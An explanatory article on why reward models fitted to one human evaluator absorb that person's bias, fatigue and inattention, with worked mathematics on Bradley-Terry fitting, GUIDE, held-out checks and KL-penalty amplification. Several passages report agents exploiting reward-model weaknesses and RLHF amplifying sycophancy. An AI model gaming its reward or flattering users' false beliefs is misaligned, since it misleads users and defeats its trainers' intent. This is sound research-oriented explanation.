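# Why reward models trained on one human evaluator overfit, and how bias, fatigue and inattention enter the reward function

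## How one person's feedback becomes a reward function

Human-guided reinforcement learning trains software agents and robots on tasks whose goal is easier to recognise than to write down. A person watches the agent and judges what it does. A program fits a mathematical function to those judgments, and the agent then learns to behave in whatever way makes that function's output high. The fitted function is the reward model, and the person is the evaluator (also called the trainer, teacher, annotator or rater). Often a single evaluator supplies all the judgments. The model then reflects not only the task but also how that person understood the goal, how their standards moved during the session, and when they stopped watching. These effects stay in the reward model after the evaluator has left. Most of the direct evidence comes from computer games and robots, but developers of large language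 models also fit reward models to human judgments, with much the same mathematics.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat is the agent. At each step it reads a state (the room is at 65°F) and takes an action (heater on or heater off). Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action it receives a numerical reward, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the 70°F target and 0 otherwise. An episode is a run of these steps from start to end. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The reward is the only information the thermostat ever gets about what anyone wants.

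This works because somebody could write the thermostat's reward in one line. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give scrambling an egg as a task whose reward nobody knows how to write. A designer can try to build a score from a robot's sensor readings, but agents often find ways to raise such a score without doing what the designer meant. Having a person score every step isn't practical either, since these systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, the person judges a small sample (less than 1% of the agent's interactions, in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues) and the model supplies the reward for the rest.

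Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward model as an estimate of a true reward that nobody has access to. They add that in matters of taste a true reward may not exist, which makes it hard to say which of an evaluator's judgments are wrong. Games are convenient for research partly because their scores can serve as the true reward.

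### Fitting a model to ratings

The simplest feedback to ask of an evaluator is a number rating what the agent has just done, called scalar feedback. Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a Tetris player this way in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Their fuller account, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), describes trainers pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) gives TAMER's scale as -1, 0 or 1.

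After each move, the program compares the feedback it received with the feedback its model predicted, and adjusts the model in proportion to the error. It then makes whichever move has the highest predicted feedback. The program does not learn from the game's own score. Knox and Stone write, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." When the feedback is 0, the program does not adjust the model, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped altogether.

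Nine people trained the Tetris agents, which were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. From then on, the agents played using only the fitted model.

Later versions replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, write out the quantity that training makes small, the loss:

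$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Here $h$ is the person's rating and $\hat{H}(s,a)$ is the model's prediction for action $a$ in state $s$. The weight $w$ is the probability that the person meant the rating for that particular action. It is needed because people react late. Warnell and colleagues spread each rating over what the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. Without the weight, a prediction of 0.2 against a rating of 0.8 is off by 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.36.

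Because the loss squares the error, the model estimates the person's average rating of a behaviour. If the person rates the same behaviour differently on different occasions, the average of those ratings gives the smallest total loss. One approval and one disapproval therefore produce a prediction of 0, the same as for behaviour the person felt neutral about.

### Fitting a model to comparisons

The alternative is to show the evaluator two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. Christiano and colleagues used pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The person could pick one, call them equal, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the program dropped the pair. Each recorded choice is a preference label. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) treats predicting a rating as a regression problem and predicting a choice as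 a classification problem.

To get from choices back to rewards, a program needs some assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the total rewards the model assigns them. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If it is higher by 3, the probability is about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

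Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labels:

$$-\big[\,y\log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

with $y=1$ if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Take the pair with a gap of 1. A label that agrees with the model costs 0.31, and a label that contradicts it costs 1.31. So the fit widens the gap when the person keeps choosing A and narrows it when they waver. Someone who picks A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100 pulls the gap towards 1, and someone who picks A in 95 out of 100 pulls it towards roughly 3.

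The more consistently an evaluator prefers a behavior, therefore, the larger the reward it receives, whatever the reason for the preference. An evaluator with a fixed quirk, such as always preferring the clip in which the agent moves faster, produces the same labels as one who knows that speed is the goal of the task, so the formula can't distinguish between them.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. How generous a person is overall therefore affects a model fitted to ratings but not one fitted to comparisons.

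The formula also predicts frequent mistakes when two clips are close in reward and almost none when they are far apart. People make mistakes even on easy questions, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 0.95. The assumption is sensible, but it uses the same 10% for a careful evaluator and a bored one.

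*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the Bradley-Terry model with cross-entropy loss as the standard framework, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate model of this kind for each user. The same loss trains reward models for language models, where the evaluator compares two written answers to a prompt instead of two clips.

### GUIDE: ten minutes of a person, then an imitation

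*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the evaluator's influence is easy to trace. In one of its tasks, Find Treasure, the agent has at most 15 seconds per episode to reach the treasure in a maze it can only partly see. The environment (the game itself) gives 10 points for reaching the treasure and subtracts 1 point for every step.

Training has two phases. In the first, the evaluator watches the agent and hovers a mouse cursor over a scale. Duke University's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* describes it as a gradient that replaces the three options of earlier systems, which were good, bad and neutral. The cursor's position becomes a rating anywhere from -1 to 1, and the program reads it at every step. To allow for reaction time, the program matches each rating to what the agent was doing a moment earlier. The delay is one second in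 Find Treasure and two in a bowling game, figures that Zhang and colleagues settled on after trying the system themselves. The program then adds the rating to the environment's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{environment}}$$

An off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the sum.

Until the agent reaches the treasure, the environment subtracts 1 point for every step, whatever the agent does. The evaluator's rating is added to this, so a step rated 1 earns 0 in total and a step rated -1 earns -2. During most of an early episode, then, any difference in immediate reward between steps comes from the evaluator's opinion.

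Meanwhile, a separate neural network receives the same states and actions and learns to predict the ratings, using the kind of regression described above. In the second phase, called post-guidance, the evaluator leaves and the network's prediction replaces the rating in the sum. In the original study, with 50 evaluators, this phase lasted ten minutes, as long as the human phase before it. Ji and Chen, who reused the recorded ratings, ran it for 50 minutes after ten minutes of human guidance in Find Treasure, so five sixths of the training used predicted ratings.

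### Why the handover makes errors permanent

While the evaluator is present, they tend to correct bad ratings. They may notice that the agent has started staying close to the walls, and lower its rating. TAMER relied on this kind of correction. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they called for learning methods that give recent feedback more weight. Once the network replaces the evaluator, there is no new feedback, and the network keeps returning the values it learned even when the agent's behavior would have led the evaluator to change them.

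Suppose that an evaluator in Find Treasure looks away for ten seconds with the cursor resting at 0.8 while the agent pushes against a wall. The recordings that Ji and Chen used hold about two ratings per second, so the lapse leaves 20 wrong ratings among the 1,200 or so from a ten-minute session, which is under 2%. These are probably harmless if the agent often runs into walls and the evaluator marks it down on the other occasions, because the average then comes out about right. But if those 20 ratings are most of what the evaluator recorded about walls, the network is likely to predict a high rating for pushing against one, and that prediction goes into the reward every time the agent does so for the next 50 minutes. TAMER's rule of ignoring zeros gave some protection against an absent trainer, but a cursor left on a continuous scale still produces ratings.

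The environment's reward limits the damage. By the numbers above, a step spent at the wall loses the agent 0.2 points instead of 1, but the agent still earns its 10 points only by finding the treasure. A TAMER agent has no such limit, since human feedback is its only source of reward. However, reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with high reward, so it finds behaviour that the model overrates. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. GUIDE's second phase omits this safeguard by design, to save the evaluator's time.

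Zhang and colleagues guarded against ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. They set aside one recorded trajectory in five and used the network's error on those to decide when to stop training. This check can't detect whether the network has learned the evaluator's quirks, because the same evaluator rated the held-out trajectories. A network that reproduced every quirk would have no error on them. The network is also designed to match the evaluator's feedback closely, so that the reward shifts as little as possible when the evaluator leaves.

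Ji and Chen warn about this other kind of overfitting, to the person giving the feedback. They write that evaluators differ in how they interpret the agent's behaviour, how consistent their feedback is, and how attentive they are during training, and that relying on any one of them risks "overfitting to that evaluator's unique biases, cognitive patterns, or momentary lapses". To reduce that risk, their system changes how GUIDE's ratings become a reward model.

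In Find Treasure, two evaluators might differ in interpretation, with one rewarding the agent for covering new ground and the other only for closing in on the treasure. An evaluator might also be inconsistent, praising wandering in the second minute and giving the same wandering a low rating in the eighth. The cursor resting at 0.8 is a lapse of attention. Each of these reaches the network as a number attached to a state and an action. Metz and colleagues propose treating the evaluator's condition, including what they know and how exhausted they are, as part of the context of each piece of feedback. GUIDE's network has no input for that condition, so if a rating was low because the evaluator was tired, the rating is fitted as if the agent's behaviour were the reason.

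## Why more feedback from the same person does not remove that person's bias

Suppose the agent in Find Treasure follows a wall for a few seconds while the evaluator's cursor sits at 0.15. The behaviour might deserve 0.5, because following a wall is a reasonable way to search a maze. But this evaluator dislikes wall-following and always marks it down by 0.3. They are also tired, which takes off another 0.1, and their hand drifts upwards by 0.05. In symbols, evaluator $i$'s judgment of behaviour $x$ at time $t$ is

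$$h_{it}(x) = r(x) + b_i(x) + s_{it}(x) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $r$ is the intended reward, the one the task's designer had in mind. The evaluator bias $b_i$ is this person's stable departure from it. The evaluator state $s_{it}$ is the effect of a passing condition such as tiredness, and the evaluator noise $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random error that averages to zero. The program records only the total, 0.15.

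In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) similarly separate stable tendencies from situational errors in people who label training data. In their example, one of two people checking factual claims lacks medical knowledge and marks a true claim about vitamin D as false both times it comes up, which is a stable tendency. The same person marks a claim about Venus true on one occasion and false on the next, which is situational. Chew and colleagues group tiredness and distraction with all other situational errors. With a single evaluator, it helps to treat them separately, because tiredness can last a whole session and push every rating in the same direction.

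The word "noise" can mislead here because *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses it to include consistent differences between judges. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment. If one oncologist always outlines a larger area for radiation than their colleagues do, that adds noise to the group's decisions. For a patient who sees only that oncologist, the difference is a bias, just as one evaluator's consistent tendencies are a bias for an agent that has no other evaluator.

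Some bias does little harm. If an evaluator rates everything 0.2 too high, the behaviours stay in the same order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a related test on language-model data. A systematic shift in the labels hardly changed the accuracy of the reward models, while random labels lowered it, to 0.80 on one benchmark with a quarter of the labels corrupted and to 0.72 with three quarters. The damaging part of a bias is the part that varies with the behaviour, like the dislike of walls, since it can change which of two behaviours gets the higher reward. (A constant offset isn't always harmless with ratings, though. In Find Treasure it would cancel part of the 1-point cost of every step.)

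### Fitting noise and learning the evaluator

Ji and Chen use "overfitting" for two different problems. When they converted GUIDE's ratings into comparisons, they counted two ratings as a tie if they differed by less than 5% of the feedback range. Without this rule, the model overfitted to tiny differences between ratings, and the agents did worse. Those differences were noise that the same person wouldn't repeat. Ji and Chen also warn about overfitting to an evaluator's biases. The person would repeat these, so a model that learns them has learned how that person actually rates.

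More data from the same person cures the fitting of noise. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows how this works with 1,394 people who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. One shared formula for turning a reward model's output into scores missed by 25.5 points (root mean squared error). Giving each person their own slope and offset brought that down to 23.7, but the estimates were erratic for people with few ratings. Raj therefore blended each person's estimate with the population average, giving the person's own estimate the weight

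$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $V$ is the uncertainty of this person's estimate. The error fell a little further, to 23.3. As someone supplies more ratings, $V$ shrinks and $\omega$ approaches 1, so the estimate ends up resting on that person's data alone.

For Raj, learning one person's bias is the goal, since the model should predict each user's own scores. The same might be true of a household robot with one owner, whose dislike of some behaviour could be what the robot should learn. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, argue that the central question is which target to estimate, such as an average person's preferences or one individual's. Whether $b_i$ counts as an error depends on that target. In Find Treasure the target is to find the treasure, so the evaluator's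 opinion of walls is an error.

A model fitted to one person's ratings, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, converges on

$$\hat{H}(x) \to r(x) + b_i(x) + \bar{s}_i(x)$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average effect of the person's states during the sessions. The noise has gone and the bias hasn't changed. Collecting more feedback brings the model closer to this function, which isn't the intended one.

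Ji and Chen's results are consistent with the claim that more feedback from one person does not remove that person's bias, but don't prove it. Their single-evaluator method, with its tie rule, beat GUIDE when the feedback came from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen attribute this to biases and noise from the weaker evaluators, but their experiment can't separate the effects of bias from those of noise.

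Even inconsistency doesn't always average out in a larger dataset. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) presents evidence from language-model annotation that people's inconsistent answers leaned towards permissive judgments of harm. If someone's errors mostly go one way, their average is off, and by the definitions above the lean counts as bias or state.

### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Imagine a pool of possible evaluators judging one behaviour. Their biases average zero and have a variance of 1, and every judgment adds noise with a variance of 4. Ignore evaluator state for now. If $k$ evaluators give $n$ judgments each and a program averages them all, the expected squared error is

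$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{kn}$$

With one evaluator giving 600 judgments, this is $1 + 4/600$, or about 1.007. With 50 evaluators giving 12 judgments each, it is $1/50 + 4/600$, or about 0.027. Noise contributes the same 0.007 in both cases because both use 600 judgments. The difference comes from bias, which shrinks only when $k$, the number of evaluators, grows.

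Additional feedback from a single evaluator stops being useful quite early. One judgment gives an expected error of 5, twelve give 1.33, 600 give 1.007, and 6,000 would give 1.0007. Five people who each give one judgment produce an expected error of $1/5 + 4/5 = 1$, slightly lower than the error from 600 judgments by one person.

The 600 judgments would also look more reliable than they are. Their average has a standard error of about 0.08, so a confidence interval computed from the ratings would be narrow. That interval would not account for the evaluator's bias, which has a typical size of 1, about twelve times the standard error.

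The figure of 1.007 is an average over the people who might have been the evaluator. An evaluator whose bias is 0.2 leaves an error of about 0.05, and one whose bias is 2 leaves an error of about 4. A single evaluator with little bias can therefore do very well, but nobody can tell from the ratings alone how biased the evaluator is.

This arithmetic is standard in educational testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the version from generalisability theory, a method for finding the sources of error in test scores. This version divides the variance due to raters' differing views of the person they are scoring by the number of raters, so having the same raters mark more test items does not reduce it. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same reasoning to explain the known finding that a person's second guess improves an estimate less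 than another person's guess does. With the variances above, two judgments from one person leave an error of 3, and one judgment from each of two people leaves 2.5.

An evaluator's state, such as fatigue, falls between bias and noise. Suppose it adds a variance of 1 that is constant within a session but independent between sessions. The expected error is about 2.007 if the single evaluator gives all 600 judgments in one session, and about 1.107 if they spread them over ten. More feedback from the same person can therefore reduce the error due to state, provided that it comes on different days and the person isn't tired on all of them.

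The result for 50 evaluators is so low because the example assumes that their biases are independent and centre on the intended reward. If everyone in the pool dislikes walls, the average rating is biased against walls too, however many people take part. The example also puts all 600 judgments on one behaviour, whereas a real session spreads them over many. Each behaviour then gets fewer ratings, which increases the noise but does not change the bias.

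### Why held-out ratings miss the problem

Zhang and colleagues checked GUIDE's feedback network on held-out trajectories that the same evaluator had rated. With the variances from the example, it is possible to work out how three models would score on such a check:

| What the model predicts | Squared error on held-out ratings | Squared error against the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| A single training rating, noise included | 8 | 5 |
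| The evaluator's average rating | 4 | 1 |
| The intended reward | 5 | 0 |

The model that memorised a noisy rating has the highest held-out error, because the held-out rating has different noise. Held-out data is meant to expose this kind of overfitting. But the model of the intended reward, which is correct, also has a higher held-out error than the model of the evaluator. It predicts 0.5 for wall-following, while this evaluator keeps giving about 0.2, and the difference counts as error. Using held-out error to decide when to stop training therefore favours networks that have learned the evaluator's bias.

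Like the training data, the held-out trajectories also come from an agent that was learning from this evaluator, so they contain more of the behaviour the evaluator encouraged and less of the behaviour the evaluator discouraged. Testing on them therefore provides little information about behaviour the agent might take up after the evaluator has left.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured how much test accuracy can overstate a model's performance when the same people supply the training and test data. They used three language datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples, and compared ordinary random splits with splits that kept some people's examples entirely out of training. On OpenBookQA, a science-question dataset, accuracy on five groups of unfamiliar writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the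 same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped for about half of the groups.

To test whether those writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so difficulty wasn't the main reason there. In the third and largest dataset, accuracy barely changed. These people wrote the examples as well as labelling them, so the models could pick up their writing style, and the numbers don't carry over to someone who watches a game and moves a cursor. Geva and colleagues' recommendation to use different annotators for training and testing still applies.

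Raj trained the reward model on 1,113 people and tested it on 278 others. Such a split is impossible with only one evaluator, so the check has to come from a second person or an outside measure of success. Zhang and colleagues had an outside measure because they tested their agents' success rate under conditions the agents hadn't met in training. A low success rate would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether the reward model was the cause. Many tasks that call for human feedback have no such measure.

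### How a small bias becomes a large change in behaviour

A bias too small to notice in the labels can still have a large effect on what the agent does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how this happens with preference labels. They are concerned that stress might shift the judgments of people who compare chatbot answers, but their equations apply to any consistent shift.

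Let $p_0$ be the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B without the bias. If a fraction $f$ of the judgments come from a shifted state, and the shift moves the probability by $\delta$, the labels as a whole show

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If an evaluator is tired for a fifth of the session and favours A by an extra 15 percentage points during that time, the overall probability of choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A constant bias of 3 percentage points has the same effect.

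The Bradley-Terry model converts this probability into a gap between two rewards. If the model fits the labels exactly, the gap changes by

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Moving from 0.50 to 0.53 increases $\Delta r$ by about 0.12. The same 3-point move has a much larger effect near the end of the scale, where going from 0.95 to 0.98 increases $\Delta r$ by about 0.95.

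More feedback from the same person makes the reward model more likely to learn that person's bias. In 600 comparisons of A with B, chance moves the share of choices for A by about 2 percentage points, which could easily hide a 3-point bias. In 6,000 comparisons, chance moves the share by only about 0.6 points, so the bias is clear in the labels and the model fits it.

Next, the agent learns from the fitted reward. Training for language models usually includes a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, which charges the new policy for departing from an earlier reference policy. The training objective is

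$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one puts more probability on behaviour that the old one rarely chose. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without it the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The policy that does best on this objective is

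$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

so an extra reward of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If the agent would otherwise have chosen A and B equally often, it now chooses A about 77% of the time. The evaluator preferred A in only 53% of comparisons.

The size of the effect depends heavily on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent would choose A 53% of the time, the same as the evaluator. At 0.01 it would almost always choose A. The formula contains only the sum of real preferences and biases, so it treats them the same way. A small bias therefore matters most when A and B are about equally good. Suppose the evaluator would prefer A 40% of the time without the bias and 43% with it. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the agent's use of A rises from about 2% to 6%, so it still chooses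 B about 94% of the time.

All of these figures are derived rather than measured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their values for $f$ and $\delta$ illustrative and write that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

For the last step they rely on a formal analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the main theorem covers any feature of behaviour. When optimisation is weak, the change in how often the feature appears is approximately

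$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

where $g$ is 1 if the behaviour has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is over what the reference policy does. Training therefore makes the feature more common if behaviour with the feature has a higher average reward than behaviour without it. The reference policy matters as well. If it almost never shows the feature, there is little for training to amplify at first.

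Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward gap to the labels. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap favours the feature exactly when the average log-odds of preferring it are positive across pairs where only one behaviour has it. Winning most comparisons isn't enough, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. When the preferences don't fit the model exactly, the conclusion still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the model's error. The proofs assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so more labels would not remove the bias they describe. Under strong optimisation, the average reward is no longer a reliable guide to the direction of the effect, because a few behaviours with very high reward can reverse it.

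Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behaviour in language models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. These results support the link between reward and behaviour, but they don't show how much of the gap in reward came from the people who labelled the data, or what happens with a single evaluator.

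GUIDE's network fits ratings directly, and Zhang and colleagues describe no KL penalty, so the factor of 3.3 doesn't apply to it. If an evaluator rates wall-following 0.12 too high, nine steps along a wall add about 1.1 points, roughly enough to offset the penalty for one additional step. That could change which of two routes of similar length the agent takes, but it is small next to the 10 points for the treasure.

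## Differences between evaluators in interpretation, strictness and leniency

Two people can watch the same agent with full attention and still rate it differently. They may interpret the task differently, or they may agree about the task but disagree about how well the agent must perform to get their approval. Both differences are stable, so both are part of the evaluator bias $b_i$.

### Reading the same task differently

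In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) gave 39 people identical instructions for training virtual dogs. Everyone had to pass a comprehension test before starting. The dogs had to learn to walk to a house along a path without stepping into the garden. In each of 24 trials, a dog took one step on a small grid, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (-1) to a few treats (+1).

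When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by their responses, two groups of 17 stood out. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other judged where the dog was, and rewarded it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door. Most of this second group had understood the goal, since 12 of the 17 had mentioned going to the house before they started. But a reward model fitted to their feedback would give similar rewards for walking towards the door and away from it, and an agent could collect reward by pacing up and down the path.

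Evaluators who compare clips can also disagree about what they are comparing. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car did better if evaluators judge only what happens during the clip, but the second did better if they judge the quality of the driving. The usual Bradley-Terry setup assumes that people judge by the reward collected during the clip. In a grid-world game, Knox and colleagues found that a model based on regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions, fitted people's choices better. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the interface can influence which they choose. Two evaluators who consistently judge in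 different ways would give this pair of cars opposite labels every time.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that reinforcement learning researchers too often treat people as noisy but unbiased. They describe feedback as personal, contextual and dynamic. Feedback is personal because it depends on someone's personality and prior knowledge. A conscientious person may evaluate an agent differently from a careless one, and a novice may be able to judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Feedback is contextual because it depends on the setting and its social norms. A doctor, for example, might check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Feedback is dynamic because people's knowledge, energy and motivation change during the interaction.

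This position paper offers research questions rather than measurements. One question is whether any measurable personality trait has a clear effect on feedback. But when a system has only one evaluator, the choice of that person and the place where they work determines the personal and contextual influences on the whole reward model.

### Setting the bar at different heights

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have a standard way of separating the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of the person marking it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models that score written summaries from 1 to 5. The method is called many-facet Rasch measurement:

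$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$ and $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$. The other two terms describe how hard it is to score well on dimension $d$ of the marking scheme and how hard it is to get from score $c$ to the next one up. Suppose $\theta_i = 1$ and the last two terms are zero. A rater choosing between a 3 and a 4 gives the 4 about 73% of the time if their severity is 0, 50% if it is 1 and 27% if it is 2. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the same kind of model to separate how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater calls comments hateful.

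Severity shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount on this scale, and the model can estimate it because several raters score the same summaries. With a single rater, adding 1 to the severity and 1 to the quality of every summary leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a low score could mean either a poor summary or a harsh rater.

### Measuring evaluators against an ideal one

Robotics researchers often test learning algorithms with a simulated evaluator, usually a "perfect oracle" that knows the best action in every state and judges each step immediately and without error. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) found simulated evaluators in 13 of the 18 robot-learning papers they reviewed for *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*. They defined five attributes of positive-or-negative feedback to describe how real people differ from this ideal.

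In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of actions. The net feedback $f_i$ is +1 if the person mostly approved of action $i$, -1 if they mostly disapproved, and 0 if they gave no feedback or approved and disapproved equally often. The rank $q_i$ runs from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best.

| Attribute | What it is meant to capture | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the person gives feedback | $\#(f_i \neq 0)/N$ |
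| Delay | How long the person takes to react | Average time from the start of the latest action to the feedback |
| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn approval | $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{mean}_{f_i=+1}(q_i) + \text{mean}_{f_i=-1}(1-q_i)\big]$ |
| Bias | How positive the person is overall | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\#(f_i=+1)/N - \#(q_i=1)/N\big]$ |
| Accuracy | How well the feedback matches the agent's performance | $\#(f_i\ \text{correct})/N$ |

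Feedback is correct if it approves of the best action or disapproves of any other. Silence counts as incorrect. "Bias" has a narrower meaning here than evaluator bias. A value of 0.5 is neutral, and higher values mean more approval than the agent's actions deserved.

Suppose an agent takes ten actions, six of them the best available. The evaluator approves of those six and of one second-best action, ranked 0.75. They disapprove of two poor actions, ranked 0 and 0.25, and miss the last one. The evaluator's frequency is 0.9, accuracy 0.8, bias 0.55 and strictness about 0.92.

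The strictness formula partly measures how well an evaluator separates good actions from bad ones, not just how strict they are. If the same evaluator had also disapproved of the second-best action, they would have been stricter, but their score would have fallen to 0.83, because the formula lowers the score for disapproving of a fairly good action. A person pressing the buttons at random would score about 0.5.

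#### The simulation

To find out which attributes affect learning, Huang and colleagues trained an agent to play Taxi, a grid-world game in which a cab picks up a passenger and drops them off. The agent combined TAMER with Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating the long-term value of each action. They started with a perfect evaluator and changed one attribute at a time, training the agent five times for 2,000 episodes at each setting.

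Less frequent, later or less accurate feedback slowed learning. Strictness made the largest difference. It was a cut-off in the simulation, so the problem with the formula doesn't arise. The agent did best with the perfect evaluator, which approved of only the best action. It did worse as the evaluator accepted lower-ranked actions, until it couldn't learn the task. This makes sense because feedback that approves equally of the best and second-best moves doesn't teach the agent to choose the better one.

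Bias had surprisingly little effect, except when the evaluator gave no negative feedback. Huang and colleagues suspect the effect was small because the game is small and the training was long. Bias mattered more in the first 250 episodes, which may be closer to a short session with a real person. The simulation may also understate the problem because its positively biased evaluator skipped some criticism but never praised a bad action, which a generous person might do.

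#### The study with people

Huang and colleagues then asked 24 people on a university campus to judge a robot arm's attempts to lower a plastic cup over a small ball-shaped robot. They excluded two who hadn't followed the instructions. The other 22 pressed one button to approve and another to disapprove while watching ten trials, drawn from five recorded runs, over 20 minutes. Almost none had much experience with robots.

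About half the participants left some actions without feedback, and all of them took time to react. About 90% had a slight positive bias. Most had strictness scores between 50% and 70%, which Huang and colleagues interpret as more lenient than the perfect evaluator. They suggest that participants saw several acceptable ways to do the task, or wanted to be kind to the robot. Leniency probably explains some of the difference from the perfect evaluator, but random presses also score 50%, so some of it could come from participants failing to tell good moves from bad ones.

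Leniency is a common tendency, but participants differed less in strictness and bias than in the frequency, delay and accuracy of their feedback. The robot arm followed recorded movements and didn't learn from the feedback, so the study can't show how much these differences would have changed a trained robot.

Afterwards, the participants adjusted sliders until a simulated evaluator behaved as they thought they had. Huang and colleagues compared the slider settings with the participants' real feedback using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank people in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. For bias it was 0.634 (p = 0.002), so people had a fair idea of how positive they had been. The correlations were -0.154 for delay, -0.011 for strictness and 0.332 for accuracy, none statistically significant. With only 22 people, the study could have missed a moderate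 relationship for accuracy. Still, eight participants thought they were at least 99% accurate, and seven thought they had reacted within a hundredth of a second. Asking evaluators to describe their own feedback is therefore a poor way to correct it, except perhaps for overall positivity.

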